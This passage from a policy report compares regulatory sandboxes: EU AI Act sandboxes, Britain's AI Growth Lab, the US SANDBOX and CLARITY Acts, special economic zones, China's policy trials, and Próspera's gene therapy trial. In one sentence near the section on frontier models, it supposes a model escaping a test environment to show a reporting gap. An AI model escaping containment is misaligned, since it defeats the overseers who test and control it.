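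The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), commented on a draft of the regulation on 6 March. The Commission had still not adopted it on 1 April, the latest confirmed status, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). The July amendments added governance and the role of data protection authorities to the matters the regulation must cover. Until common rules exist, each country has to design its own, and the Service warned that companies might choose the laxest sandbox. It also repeated a World Bank warning that paperwork and a shortage of resources could outweigh the benefits.

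Resources are already short. CMS attributes the longer timetable partly to delays in setting up national authorities. A country without a working AI authority has nobody to run a sandbox, and an extra year will help only if governments use it to hire people who can test AI systems. The Act requires governments to provide sufficient resources but sets no minimum number of staff.

Spain's pilot took 12 high-risk systems through the Act's requirements before those requirements applied to anyone, so it needed no waiver. Its main result was practical guidance on how to comply. Companies outside the pilot can also use this guidance, which makes the pilot a modest form of regulatory learning.

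Such a pilot can show that a documentation requirement is unclear, or that a small company doesn't know how to test for bias. It is less useful for showing whether the requirements prevent harm, which would take data on people affected by similar systems with and without those requirements. The systems in the pilot came from the high-risk category, so its lessons are about particular uses of AI and have little to do with the general abilities of a frontier model.

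### The Council's recommendation on sandboxes

On 4 December 2026 the Council of the EU, where national governments meet, announced common principles for all regulatory sandboxes. Unlike the AI Act, the principles allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that countries should set clear conditions for taking part, which could cover eligibility, liability, confidentiality and an exit strategy. They should also have procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm.

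The recommendation encourages cross-border sandboxes, in which participating authorities would agree in advance on how to divide their responsibilities and which legal arrangements apply. GFIN's global sandbox had trouble with this. The recommendation also gives guidance on collecting and analysing results, and calls for overdue joint work on how to evaluate sandboxes.

None of this is binding. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) nevertheless considers the Commission's September proposal more significant than it looked, as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. That may prove right if countries compare results and change their laws accordingly. Although the proposal calls for evaluation, the Commission did not prepare an impact assessment for it, according to a Dutch government briefing published as 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026). The recommendation leaves the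 scope of the AI Act's sandboxes unchanged, so it does not bring general-purpose models into them.

### Britain's plan to change the law for selected firms

Britain's proposal goes further than the AI Act. In *AI Growth Lab* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked for views on a sandbox that would let firms use AI where current law hinders it. The call for evidence ran from 21 October 2025 to 2 January 2026.

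The department's main complaint is that many laws were written for work done by people. Under the rules on medical radiation, for example, only an identifiable, registered professional can take legal responsibility for interpreting a scan, so AI can flag a possible tumour or draft a report but cannot complete the interpretation alone. The department suggests a supervised pilot in which it could. Planning decisions also need a human decision-maker, and some of the laws that restrict delivery robots on pavements date from 1835. Like Utah's restriction on who may renew a prescription, these rules limit what a finished product may do for customers. They do not restrict how a developer may train a frontier model or whom it may release the model to.

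Ministers cannot suspend Acts of Parliament by opening a sandbox. DSIT therefore suggests a new Act that would let them create each sandbox through secondary legislation, which Parliament examines much more briefly. That legislation would change specified rules for a limited time. Each participating firm would receive a licence with its own safeguards, monitoring and restrictions. The Lab, run by either central government or a lead regulator, could stop a pilot at any time.

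If a pilot succeeded, ministers could make the change permanent for every firm, again through secondary legislation. This is a sensible answer to the problem in Canada, where crypto platforms stayed on individual waivers for years because nobody had settled the general rules. It also provides a direct way to turn lessons from a pilot into law, which the MHRA's Airlock lacks. But the department explains in detail how a successful pilot could loosen a rule, and not how a bad result would lead to a stricter one.

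Some protections would be off limits. The department intends these "red lines" to include consumer protection, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. Customers would keep their usual rights to compensation. Yet the radiation rules the department wants to test are also safety provisions, because they protect patients from unnecessary exposure. The department could argue that it would change only the rule about who reads the scan, not the limits on exposure. That argument would require a narrow definition of "safety provisions", and the consultation leaves the definition open. Later in the consultation, the department asks respondents which rules should be untouchable, but its examples do not include safety.

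The economic case for changing the law is also weaker than DSIT suggests. Citing the OECD, it expects participants to attract 6.6 times more investment than they would without a sandbox. For the FCA's sandbox, the BIS economists found an increase of only 15%, and Hellmann and colleagues found no significant increase. The department also claims that sandboxes that modify statutes can bring exceptional returns. Its leading example is the FCA's programme, which it credits with getting products to market 40% faster, but the FCA can waive only its own rules. The programme is therefore better evidence for a mostly advisory sandbox than for the power to modify statutes that the department wants.

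One of the consultation's questions, on how far the Lab would make it easier to develop or adopt AI, also leaned towards a favourable answer. Respondents could choose "much easier", "somewhat easier", no effect or "don't know", but had no option to say it would make this harder. They could describe disadvantages in their own words in a separate question, particularly compared with single-regulator sandboxes.

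In June 2026 the government launched an advisory version for legal services, with places for 10 to 12 participants and up to nine months of support. Because it is advisory, it can operate under existing law. A firm could use it to find out who is responsible when an AI system gives a client bad advice, but not to escape that responsibility. The larger plan still depends on new legislation.

### Who has taken part

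No frontier developer is confirmed to have tested a frontier model in Spain's pilot, a sandbox under the AI Act or Britain's Growth Lab. One could have done so without public knowledge, because the programmes do not have to name their participants. The AI Act requires the AI Office to publish a list of sandboxes, but not of the companies in them. The FCA, by contrast, names the firms it admits.

The AI Office's sandbox, the one most relevant to frontier developers, is still only an option. Spain chose systems for its sandbox based on their high-risk uses. Britain's proposal invites "global AI developers" to apply alongside start-ups and large British companies, so a frontier developer could take part in a future pilot. It would probably bring a product for a regulated profession, because that is where the department sees rules it could relax. Britain has no general statute on training or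 releasing frontier models for a sandbox to suspend.

Frontier models are more likely to enter these programmes inside other companies' products. NHS England's summarising tool in the AI Airlock ran on Claude models, but NHS England was the participant, and it tested whether the summaries were complete and readable. A law firm could similarly test how often an AI assistant invents precedents, which would be useful to its clients and perhaps to the regulator. But a customer normally uses the model through the supplier's interface, with the supplier's safeguards switched on. Neither the customer nor a regulator supervising its test can inspect the training process or examine versions that the developer uses only internally.

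## What would the proposed US federal waiver programme allow?

Utah's waivers cover only state rules. The SANDBOX Act (S. 2750), a bill that Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced on 10 September 2025, would create a waiver sandbox for federal rules. Companies could apply for up to ten years of relief from almost any federal regulation that impedes an AI product.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already urged the creation of AI sandboxes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. Under the plan, researchers and companies would test AI tools quickly "while committing to open sharing of data and results", in a passage FedScoop quotes. Cruz's bill does not include that condition. Participants would report to the government but would not have to publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information.

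### How an application would work

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, would have a year from enactment to open the programme. Any company under US jurisdiction could apply if it has a business incorporated or mainly based in the United States, or plans to set one up within 180 days of signing an agreement.

The bill would let a company apply to have federal agencies' rules waived or modified, including regulations, guidance and even answers to frequently asked questions, but not statutes (AGORA, *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025*, 2025). The company would list each rule and explain why it wants the change. For example, a lender might want an AI model to decide who gets a loan but be unable to explain the model's refusals easily. The US Chamber of Commerce has already asked the government to relax the requirement that lenders give reasons, according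 to *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026). Under the bill, the lender could be exempted from an agency's detailed rules about explanations, but it would still have to give reasons for refusing credit because a statute imposes that basic duty.

The lender would also have to describe at least one benefit, which could be helping consumers, creating jobs, furthering AI innovation or making its own business more efficient. It would then explain why the benefits outweigh the risks of harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. The bill defines economic damage narrowly, as "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". A family wrongly refused a mortgage suffers no physical harm to its property, so the lender could argue that a wrongful refusal counts only if it is also an unfair practice.

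OSTP would have 14 days to forward the application to each agency whose rules the waiver would affect. The agency would then have 90 days to decide, with one possible 30-day extension. An agency that refuses would have to explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely that harm is, and why it could not approve part of the request. The Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, a collection of endorsements, quotes the Abundance Institute, a think tank, praising the bill because it "flips the burden onto regulators".

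If the agency misses its deadline, OSTP must presume that it does not object and may go ahead. Public Citizen's *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block*, a consumer group's statement, calls this an automatic waiver, which is a slight overstatement because no waiver takes effect until the company signs a written agreement with OSTP and the agency. The bill does not specify what happens if an agency that never replied also declines to sign. The EU also treats a regulator's silence as consent for tests on real people, but only for six months at first.

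If the agency refused, the lender could appeal to OSTP's director, who would have 60 days to decide whether the lender had answered the agency's concerns and could then approve the waiver. The bill's list of decisions that people can challenge in court includes an agency's decision and the renewal of a waiver, but not the director's ruling on an appeal. A court might still review that ruling under general administrative law.

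Once the agreement is in force, the government could not fine or prosecute the lender for breaking the waived rules as long as the lender kept to the agreement's terms. Consumers would keep any existing right to sue for actual damages, and the lender would have to warn them publicly that the product was a test and might not work as intended. The lender would also have to report any incident that harms consumers within 72 hours. That period starts when the incident occurs, not when the company discovers it, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI*. A lender might need months of decisions to notice that its model was turning down one group unfairly, and by then it would have missed many reporting deadlines.

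A waiver lasts two years, and the company can renew it up to four times. OSTP must grant each renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company is breaking the agreement and can't correct the problem. The company can renew without showing that anyone has learned anything from the test.

The reporting duties are more demanding. The lender would report near the start, middle and end of its first term on how many consumers it had served, what unexpected risks had appeared and what harm it had caused. OSTP would give Congress an annual report that names every participant, whereas the EU's AI Act lets companies take part without the public knowing.

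OSTP would also send Congress a yearly message about rules that Congress should amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. Congress could then act by simple majority, with no filibuster in the Senate. Like Britain's Growth Lab plan, this process for turning test results into law is designed to loosen rules. Read literally, the bill requires OSTP to explain why each rule it has waived "should be amended or repealed", and to do the same for rules that agencies refused to waive. The bill has no matching procedure for recommending a new protection after a bad result.

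### The bill's progress and a version for finance

Congress has not passed the SANDBOX Act. In May 2026, Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2750*, still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to Cruz's own committee on the day he introduced it. Cruz has since been negotiating a broader bill on catastrophic AI risks with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. The negotiators had published no text when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the talks in September, so outsiders could not tell whether the broader bill would include a sandbox.

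A separate sandbox for finance did get into a larger bill, the CLARITY Act, which is mainly about cryptocurrency markets. Each federal financial regulator would set up or designate an "AI innovation lab", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026). Firms could apply to their own regulator to run test projects, which at least gives the first decision to people who know the industry. Applicants would have to show safeguards against money laundering and protections for consumers and financial stability.

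In August 2026, a coalition of 78 organisations asked senators to remove the labs from the CLARITY Act (PYMNTS, *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act*, 2026). Americans for Financial Reform's *Sandbox or Quicksand* (2026) argues that regulators would end up rubber-stamping very risky projects. The Senate failed to advance the bill in September (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). It was still pending in late October after losing a procedural vote by 49 to 50 (EconoTimes, *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*, 2026).

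### The arguments for and against

Cruz argues that outdated or inflexible federal rules hold back American developers, and that if China wins the AI race, the technology will carry the values of a surveillance state. *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, adds that agencies seldom revisit old rules, citing a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that they had never updated 68% of federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once. The survey shows neglect, but a rule that nobody has updated may still work well, and most federal rules have nothing to do with AI.

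The better evidence for the bill comes from particular rules. Kraus cites several from industry's submissions to OSTP, such as transport regulations that assume a human driver and 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of quantitative models. A supervised trial could show whether a rule written for drivers protects anyone when there is no driver. Kraus thinks that self-driving cars arguably need new standards, and that the bill does nothing to favour adapting a rule over abolishing it.

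Large technology companies, including Microsoft, Dell and the chip designer Arm, endorsed the bill. Meta praised its "broad scope", the feature opponents dislike most. Public Citizen fears that companies will treat Americans as test subjects. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (September 2026), from the Center for American Progress, called the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation.

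*The Rise of OIRA 2.0* explains that Congress has for decades let agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency waive some of their own rules for companies. But the heads of the agencies hold those powers, which come with some transparency and a chance for the public to comment. The paper's author, Goodwin, of the Center for Progressive Reform, worries that a White House office granting relief one company at a time will invite political favours. As a recent example, he describes how the Trump administration set up an email address to solicit requests for exemptions from air pollution standards.

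The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that supports the idea of a federal sandbox, shares some of this concern. It warns that presidents could give favoured firms a decade of special treatment and use waivers as a "fast pass" around Congress. It also points out that the bill gives OSTP and the agencies no money for the extra work. An overstretched agency is more likely to miss its 90-day deadline, and its silence would then be treated as no objection.

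Cato supports the idea partly by citing a World Bank survey in which half of the agencies running sandboxes said they had revised regulations because of them. This is some evidence that sandboxes help regulators learn, but the agencies were judging their own programmes, and the figure does not separate the effect of waivers from that of ordinary contact with firms.

### Experiment or general exemption?

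Critics can make their case most clearly by comparing the bill with sandboxes that already exist.

| | FCA sandbox | Utah's AI programme | SANDBOX Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually about six months | First term up to 12 months | Two years, renewable up to ten |
| Number of customers | Capped for each test | Limited in each agreement | No cap required |
| Who grants relief | FCA, from its own rules | AI office and the field's regulator together | The agency, or OSTP on appeal |
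| Early end | FCA can stop the test | At any time, under Doctronic's contract | If the company breaks the agreement and doesn't fix it |

The length is hard to justify as an experiment. Nabil (2025), in *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, supports sandboxes and suggests one to two years for AI, with extensions of a few months. A harm common enough to show up in a test would normally appear well within that time. A company that has been exempt from a rule for ten years will have built its business around the exemption, much as the Canadian crypto platforms did.

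The bill mentions testing "on a limited basis" but doesn't cap the number of customers, so an agency that wanted a small trial would have to insist on a cap in the agreement. It would also need to add a condition for stopping the test, since the bill gives no power to revoke a waiver merely because the product turns out to be dangerous. An agency could include both terms, but OSTP can overrule an agency that refuses a waiver.

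Nabil objects to the override because OSTP is not a regulator and lacks both enforcement powers and the expertise of an agency such as the FDA. OSTP's incentives are also a problem, because the bill defines the programme's purpose as encouraging AI development, jobs and economic opportunity, and does not mention learning or safety. An office with that purpose and the final say is even more likely than an ordinary regulator to become what Allen calls a "cheerleader".

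The bill would let OSTP apply for waivers itself, without any company or product in mind, if it believes they would advance AI. If the agency refuses, OSTP could overrule the refusal, which means it would decide its own appeal. Any company could then apply to use the waiver by signing an agreement. This provision looks the least like an experiment, because a waiver open to everyone for up to ten years is close to a general rule change. Overall, the bill would create an exemption programme with good reporting duties. An agency could run a real experiment within the programme, but the bill doesn't require one.

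Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets a shorter limit. It lets the state's Department of Information Resources approve tests of AI systems for up to 36 months, with extensions for good cause. Participants can operate without state licences or other authorisations that the programme waives, and the state attorney general cannot take action against them for breaking the waived rules during the test. The state cannot waive the Act's own bans, such as the one on AI systems intended to encourage self-harm, whereas the SANDBOX Act does not protect any federal regulation from being waived.

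### What it would change for frontier models

Frontier developers face few federal safety rules that the programme could waive. President Trump signed an executive order that set up federal reviews of new frontier models, but these reviews are voluntary (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, June 2026). Frontier developers are subject to general laws, such as the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but OSTP could not waive that ban because it is in a statute. Cato concedes that regulation has not significantly hindered consumer AI, and sees the main obstacles in fields such as healthcare, transport and finance. For now, the bill would mostly help companies use frontier models in those fields.

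Steptoe believes that OSTP could waive export controls on AI hardware, software and services. These controls are meant to keep powerful technology from foreign rivals, but national security is not among the risks that the bill tells agencies to weigh against the benefits. An agency could cite the risk of bodily harm if, for example, an exported model might help someone build a weapon, but it would have more trouble fitting espionage into the bill's categories.

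The bill could matter much more later, because it would also cover regulations that agencies write after it passes. The Senate negotiators are considering a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models and a government power to block unsafe ones. If Congress put those in a statute, OSTP could not waive them. But Congress usually lets an agency set the details, such as which tests a developer must run and when it must report the results. OSTP could waive those rules unless the new law prohibited it. The 72-hour reports would not make up for the waived rules, since they cover harm to consumers. A model that escaped from a test environment without harming any consumer would not trigger one.

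Kraus states that the federal programme could not rescind state laws, and Steptoe expects that states could probably still enforce theirs against a company with a waiver. For example, a waiver would not excuse large frontier developers from California's SB 53, which requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

Other proposals threaten SB 53. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. But a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill under negotiation in the Senate would also override state AI laws. If Congress passed either bill along with the SANDBOX Act, federal duties would replace state duties that OSTP cannot waive, and OSTP could waive any of the federal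 duties that an agency had written.

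## What have special economic zones and charter cities shown?

Special economic zones are far more common than sandboxes. Thibault Serlet, a co-founder of the think tank Startup Societies Foundation, estimated for the trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology that around 5,000 operate worldwide. Most research on them asks whether they speed up growth. Growth also matters for regulatory learning. Supporters hope a thriving zone will persuade the rest of the country to copy its rules, but copying them makes sense only if the rules caused the growth.

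### Growth close to the national average

Few zones publish comparable economic figures, so the World Bank's *Special Economic Zones* (2017) used each zone's brightness at night, measured by satellite, as a rough guide to its economic activity. It followed 346 zones in 22 countries from 2007 to 2012 and calculated the ratio of each zone's growth in brightness to its country's. A ratio of 1 means the zone kept pace with the country.

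The average ratio was 0.98 and the median 0.95, so the typical zone grew slightly more slowly than its country. Only 65 zones did considerably better, with a ratio above 1.1, while about a quarter fell well behind. The most successful zones grew fastest in their early years and then slowed towards the pace of the areas around them. Neighbouring areas gained too, but the effect dropped sharply beyond 20 kilometres.

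Most of the features governments choose when designing a zone made little difference. Company tax breaks mattered only marginally, and an independent zone regulator didn't help much either. Size and location mattered more, with larger zones doing better. Zones for low-tech, labour-intensive work also outgrew high-tech ones. If rules explain so little of the difference between zones, a zone's growth is weak evidence that its rules are good.

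The study can't show how the same places would have grown without a zone. Governments may choose promising sites, which would make zones look better than they are, or struggling ones, which would make zones look worse. The sample also leaves out zones that never started operating, as well as very small and very large ones. Of the 346 zones, 103 were in Vietnam and only five in sub-Saharan Africa. VoxDev's *Special economic zones in Africa* reports that Africa had 203 operating zones by 2022, but that only a handful of studies had examined whether they work.

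Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares charitable causes, could find no true charter city to study when it reviewed the idea in 2021, so it relied heavily on the World Bank's figures. It estimated that money spent promoting charter cities would return 127 times its cost over 50 years, compared with about 1,000 times for the charities that the evaluator GiveWell rates most highly. The 127 figure is an average across a wide range of modeled outcomes, with a 40–50% chance of a negative return and a 5% chance of a return above 1,000 times. The model left out any benefit from other places copying a successful city, and Rethink Priorities warned readers not to take its results literally.

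### Why Shenzhen is a poor guide

Supporters of charter cities often cite Shenzhen. In 1980 China created a special economic zone of about 300 square kilometres around a town of 30,000 people. Average income there rose from about $122 a year to $13,196 in 2008, and the population eventually passed 12 million.

Shenzhen was about 30 times the size of the largest zone in the World Bank's sample, and it had advantages that few new zones can match. Mark Lutter, who founded the Charter Cities Institute to promote such cities, acknowledges that nearby Hong Kong supplied investment and knowledge and that China's huge domestic market attracted trade. China had also been more economically repressive than most poor countries are today, and it had forcibly kept people from moving to cities, so lifting those restrictions released demand that had built up for years. Lutter still thinks other countries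 could achieve 20% to 30% of China's poverty reduction by adapting its approach, but he calls this a personal estimate.

Shenzhen is also an unrepresentative example, because people cite it for having succeeded. Rethink Priorities was very unsure how much Shenzhen's example contributed to China's later liberalisation, compared with other causes such as pressure from countries that wanted to trade with China. It also doubted that one more success would change many minds, because a leader who agrees to host a charter city probably believes in market reform already.

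A charter city could still be useful for testing rules that nobody has tried. But the reviewers estimated that building one could take a decade and judging it fairly another, which is far too slow for frontier AI. There would also be few such cities, all different, so it would be hard to tell which rules had caused which results. The reviewers thought that reform zones in existing cities could provide most of the same knowledge sooner and for less money. Few governments seem to be seeking that knowledge. A 2019 United Nations report, quoted in the review, found that only a few countries regularly assess their zones.

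### How China chose its trial sites

Shenzhen was part of a much larger effort by the Chinese government, which since the 1980s has tried out policies in selected places, often in several rounds, before deciding whether to apply them nationwide. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 of these experiments, which central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. Some took place in special zones like Shenzhen, but many were in ordinary provinces, cities and counties. Their subjects ranged from carbon trading to farm insurance.

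This system turned trials into general rules far more directly than Britain's AI Airlock has. About 54% of the experiments became national policy. The government dropped the rest, so the trials were more than a formality, but it usually just stopped expanding failed experiments instead of openly cancelling them.

A trial is a good guide to national policy only if the trial sites resemble the country. China's National Development and Reform Commission, which oversees many of the experiments, says that sites should be fairly representative. To check, Wang and Yang compared average economic output (GDP) per person in the trial sites with that in comparable places outside the trial, using figures from the year before each experiment began. They calculated:

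t = (Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Ȳ₁ is average GDP per person in the trial sites, and Ȳ₀ is the average elsewhere. Each s² measures how much places within a group differ from one another, and each n is the number of places in the group. A positive t means the trial sites were richer on average, and a large t means chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

The trial sites were richer in 80.7% of the experiments. In about half of all experiments, the researchers could reject the hypothesis that the sites were representative, at the lenient 10% significance level. The bias was worse for policies the government was less sure about, where an unbiased trial matters most. The average t-statistic was 2.95 for these policies, compared with 2.12 for those the government had already scheduled for national adoption.

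Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias towards richer sites to political incentives. Local politicians who took part in a successful experiment were 22.3% more likely to be promoted, while those who took part in a failed one had no such advantage. When a ministry's new head had previously worked in a province, the ministry also gave that province 28.8% more experiments. Sites were more representative when the central government assigned them than when local governments could volunteer, which supports Allen's concern about relying on firms that volunteer for sandboxes.

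Local officials also made an extra effort during trials. Wang and Yang compared trial counties' spending in the field each policy concerned, such as agriculture, with their spending in other fields and with spending in counties outside the trial. Each additional experiment raised spending in the relevant field by about 5%. Other counties did not make a similar increase when the policy became national.

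Together, richer sites and extra effort can make a policy look much more effective than it is. Suppose a farm policy raises output by 6% in rich counties and 2% in poor ones, and that 30% of the country's counties are rich and all counties are the same size. The national gain would be 3.2%, but a trial in which 80% of the counties are rich would show a gain of 5.2%. If extra spending during the trial added another percentage point, the measured gain would be 6.2%, almost twice the national gain.

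Wang and Yang found that China's government did not fully allow for these distortions. Policies tested in richer places were more likely to become national. So were policies whose trial sites received a windfall from land development, even though the windfall was unrelated to the policy's merits. After national adoption, places that resembled the trial sites benefited more than others. The version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Wang and Yang (2025), reaches the same main conclusions about site selection, effort and how the government interpreted the results.

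*Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) found that the system also became less flexible after 2013, as a turn towards central control reduced local adaptation, often at an economic cost. A government that wants to learn from local trials therefore has to choose the sites itself while leaving local officials enough freedom to experiment.

### From Romer's idea to Próspera

The economist Paul Romer developed the modern idea of charter cities in 2008. He first persuaded the president of Madagascar to host two, but a coup removed the president less than two months later, and the new government denounced the plan as treason.

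Honduras amended its constitution in 2011 to allow similar zones. Romer agreed to join a commission to oversee them, but the government signed an investment deal without the commission's consent. The Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional in 2012, and Congress dismissed the four justices who had voted against the zones. Romer distanced himself from the project, as Rethink Priorities recounts.

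Honduras's Congress passed a new law in 2013 that created "zones for employment and economic development", known by their Spanish acronym, ZEDEs. Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán, dates from 2017. A private company runs it, and its backers include the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In 2021 it covered 58 acres, closer to the size of a neighbourhood than a city. More than 300 companies have since registered there, according to Pharmaceutical Technology, and business taxes can be as low as 1%.

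Próspera is most unusual in letting companies choose which rules to follow. According to The New Republic's *The Island Where People Go to Cheat Death*, a biotech company there can operate under common law, adopt the regulations of a country in the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), or write its own. Instead of getting a regulator's approval, it has to buy insurance.

Insurance could replace some regulation, because an insurer that pays for injuries has a reason to turn away dangerous products or charge more for them. Insurance works less well when harm appears years later or nobody can trace it to the product. An insurer also loses nothing if a treatment is harmless but useless. In Próspera, the only firm selling these policies belonged to Próspera, which benefits when more companies move there.

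The zones became a central issue in Honduras's 2021 election, and in April 2022, under President Xiomara Castro, Congress voted to repeal the law that authorized them. The Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional in September 2024. Próspera had already begun an international arbitration case in December 2022, although The New Republic presents the case as a response to the ruling. Próspera argues that Honduras had promised it could operate long-term, and is seeking about $10.78 billion, more than a quarter of the country's annual GDP.

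The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026. In June, El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) reported that the zone was consolidating its territory on Roatán and pursuing its claim despite the court's decision. Honduras rejoined ICSID, the World Bank's body for investment disputes, on 16 August after almost two years outside it, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026). *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) stated that the zones "remain legally void". By late October, supporters had begun a new push for the zones and popular movements were mobilising against it, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article hostile to the zones.

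Closing a zone can therefore cost far more than ending a sandbox test. Honduras, for example, could owe billions for shutting a zone that two of its three branches of government have rejected.

### A gene therapy tested on 43 people

Medicine gives the clearest test of whether companies can learn about safety under light rules. In the United States a new drug normally goes through three phases of trials, which check its safety, find the right dose and establish whether it works. About 90% of drugs fail during these trials. In Próspera a company can start selling a drug once it has shown that the drug is safe, which is roughly the equivalent of passing phase 1.

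Minicircle, a small US company, was the first to test a new drug there. Its treatment uses a plasmid, a ring of DNA, to carry a gene into the body's cells. The cells should then produce more follistatin, which suppresses a protein that limits muscle growth. Minicircle intends to sell the treatment to healthy people who want to be stronger or live longer.

The trial ran from August 2022 to August 2023, according to its registry entry, *Safety and Efficacy of an Injectable Follistatin Plasmid Gene Therapy in Humans*. It enrolled 43 people, who had to be open to "morphological change". They received the treatment at a nearby stem-cell clinic, the Global Alliance for Regenerative Medicine (GARM), and staff observed them briefly afterwards. According to MedPath, participants could then report side effects through an online form, and they gave blood before the injection and three months later so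 that the company could compare their follistatin levels.

The ethics board that approved the trial belonged to GARM, the clinic that now sells the treatment. Leigh Turner, who directs a health ethics centre at the University of California, Irvine, told The New Republic that such a board might approve whatever the company planned. Mac Davis, Minicircle's co-founder, replied that the process was similar to the American one. Davis also said that the company had measured participants' muscle mass and bone density, and that they did not have to pay.

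Fortune (2023) reported that Minicircle's injection was on sale for $25,000 by December 2023 and that the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson had received it for free. Minicircle's own report describes favourable results after three months, but the company had published nothing in a peer-reviewed journal when The New Republic's article appeared. Gene Food, a nutrition website, mentions a preprint with mildly encouraging results.

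Even if none of the 43 participants had suffered serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of such harm would be about 7% under the 3/n rule. That figure covers only harm that appeared during follow-up and participants chose to report.

The trial provides even less evidence about whether the treatment works. Follistatin levels can vary naturally, so the injection might not have caused a higher reading three months later. A placebo group would have helped to distinguish the treatment's effect from natural variation. David Ishee, a biohacker who took a follistatin gene therapy and published the results, found them too noisy to interpret.

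Outside scientists have therefore had to judge the therapy mostly by its design. The biologist Max Berry published a scathing review of it. The LessWrong post *on minicircle* agrees with Berry that the therapy is unlikely to work, and suggests a more efficient way of delivering the DNA into cells. Fight Aging!'s *A Shabby Pop-Sci Article on the Minicircle Trial of Follistatin Gene Therapy* (2023) quotes *MIT Technology Review* as reporting that most scientists it spoke to were also sceptical. Only a controlled trial could settle whether the therapy works, and Minicircle had little commercial reason to run one once it could sell the injection.

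Minicircle's next study combines follistatin with a second gene, klotho, which has extended lifespan in animals. It started in December 2025 with 30 participants aged 50 to 80 and again no placebo group, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *Safety and Efficacy of Klotho and Follistatin Gene Therapy*. Syfrah reports that the company has promised to put anonymised data in a public repository once it publishes the results. Outsiders could then check its analysis, but they still couldn't tell how the participants would have fared without the treatment.

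### The dispute over offshore medicine

Defenders of Próspera argue that ordinary regulation also causes deaths. Niklas Anzinger, who co-founded a longevity community inside the zone, points out that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research has halved about every nine years since 1950. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan speaks of an "invisible graveyard" of people who died waiting for drugs, and believes patients have a right to take unapproved ones. She adds that doctors already prescribe approved drugs for conditions in which nobody has tested them, so proof that a drug works for each use can't be essential.

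Delay does harm, but critics dispute how much of that harm comes from regulation. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that in many areas the obstacle is the science. He thinks the US requirement to show that a drug works is not especially harsh, because the developer chooses the disease, the patients and the dose, and so can test the drug under the best conditions. Flanigan's comparison with approved drugs is also imperfect, since those drugs have already passed larger trials for at least one condition.

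The argument that waiting for trials harms patients is strongest for people who are dying and have no other treatment. Próspera's companies have mostly offered healthy people treatments meant to grow muscle, grow hair or extend life, and these customers lose much less by waiting for a proper trial. Rich Lee, a biohacker who moved to the zone, wanted it to concentrate on rare diseases instead. He told The New Republic that he thought the goal was medical tourism and that nobody planned to complete clinical trials.

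Defenders also say that light rules make treatment affordable, though a low price helps patients only if the treatment works. Minicircle's chief scientific officer told Bloomberg that most gene therapies cost more than $1 million, so $25,000 looks cheap.

Y. Tony Yang, a professor of health policy at George Washington University, accepts that the zone might provide early evidence of safety and push regulators to consider faster approval for some drugs, but only with rigorous oversight. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School sees some value in it as a demonstration of a different legal model, but he doubts it will show which treatments work and thinks it mainly serves a few wealthy people who already believe in them.

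So far the zone has produced little research of any kind. GARM confirmed in March 2025 that it had completed only two studies, Minicircle's and one by Unlimited Bio, whose patients paid for their own treatment. Anzinger blamed political uncertainty, which had discouraged investors. That explanation is reasonable, so Próspera is not a fair test of what a secure zone might achieve.

Even with political stability, companies would still struggle to get regulators elsewhere to accept their data. Ivan Morgunov, who runs Unlimited Bio, doesn't believe that US or European regulators would approve the company's therapies based on human data from Próspera. Ethan Perlstein, the founder of a rare-disease company, decided against running studies there for the same reason. This gives companies with the most serious medical ambitions a reason to stay away, but not those that only want to sell treatments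 to visitors, since they don't need a regulator to accept their data.

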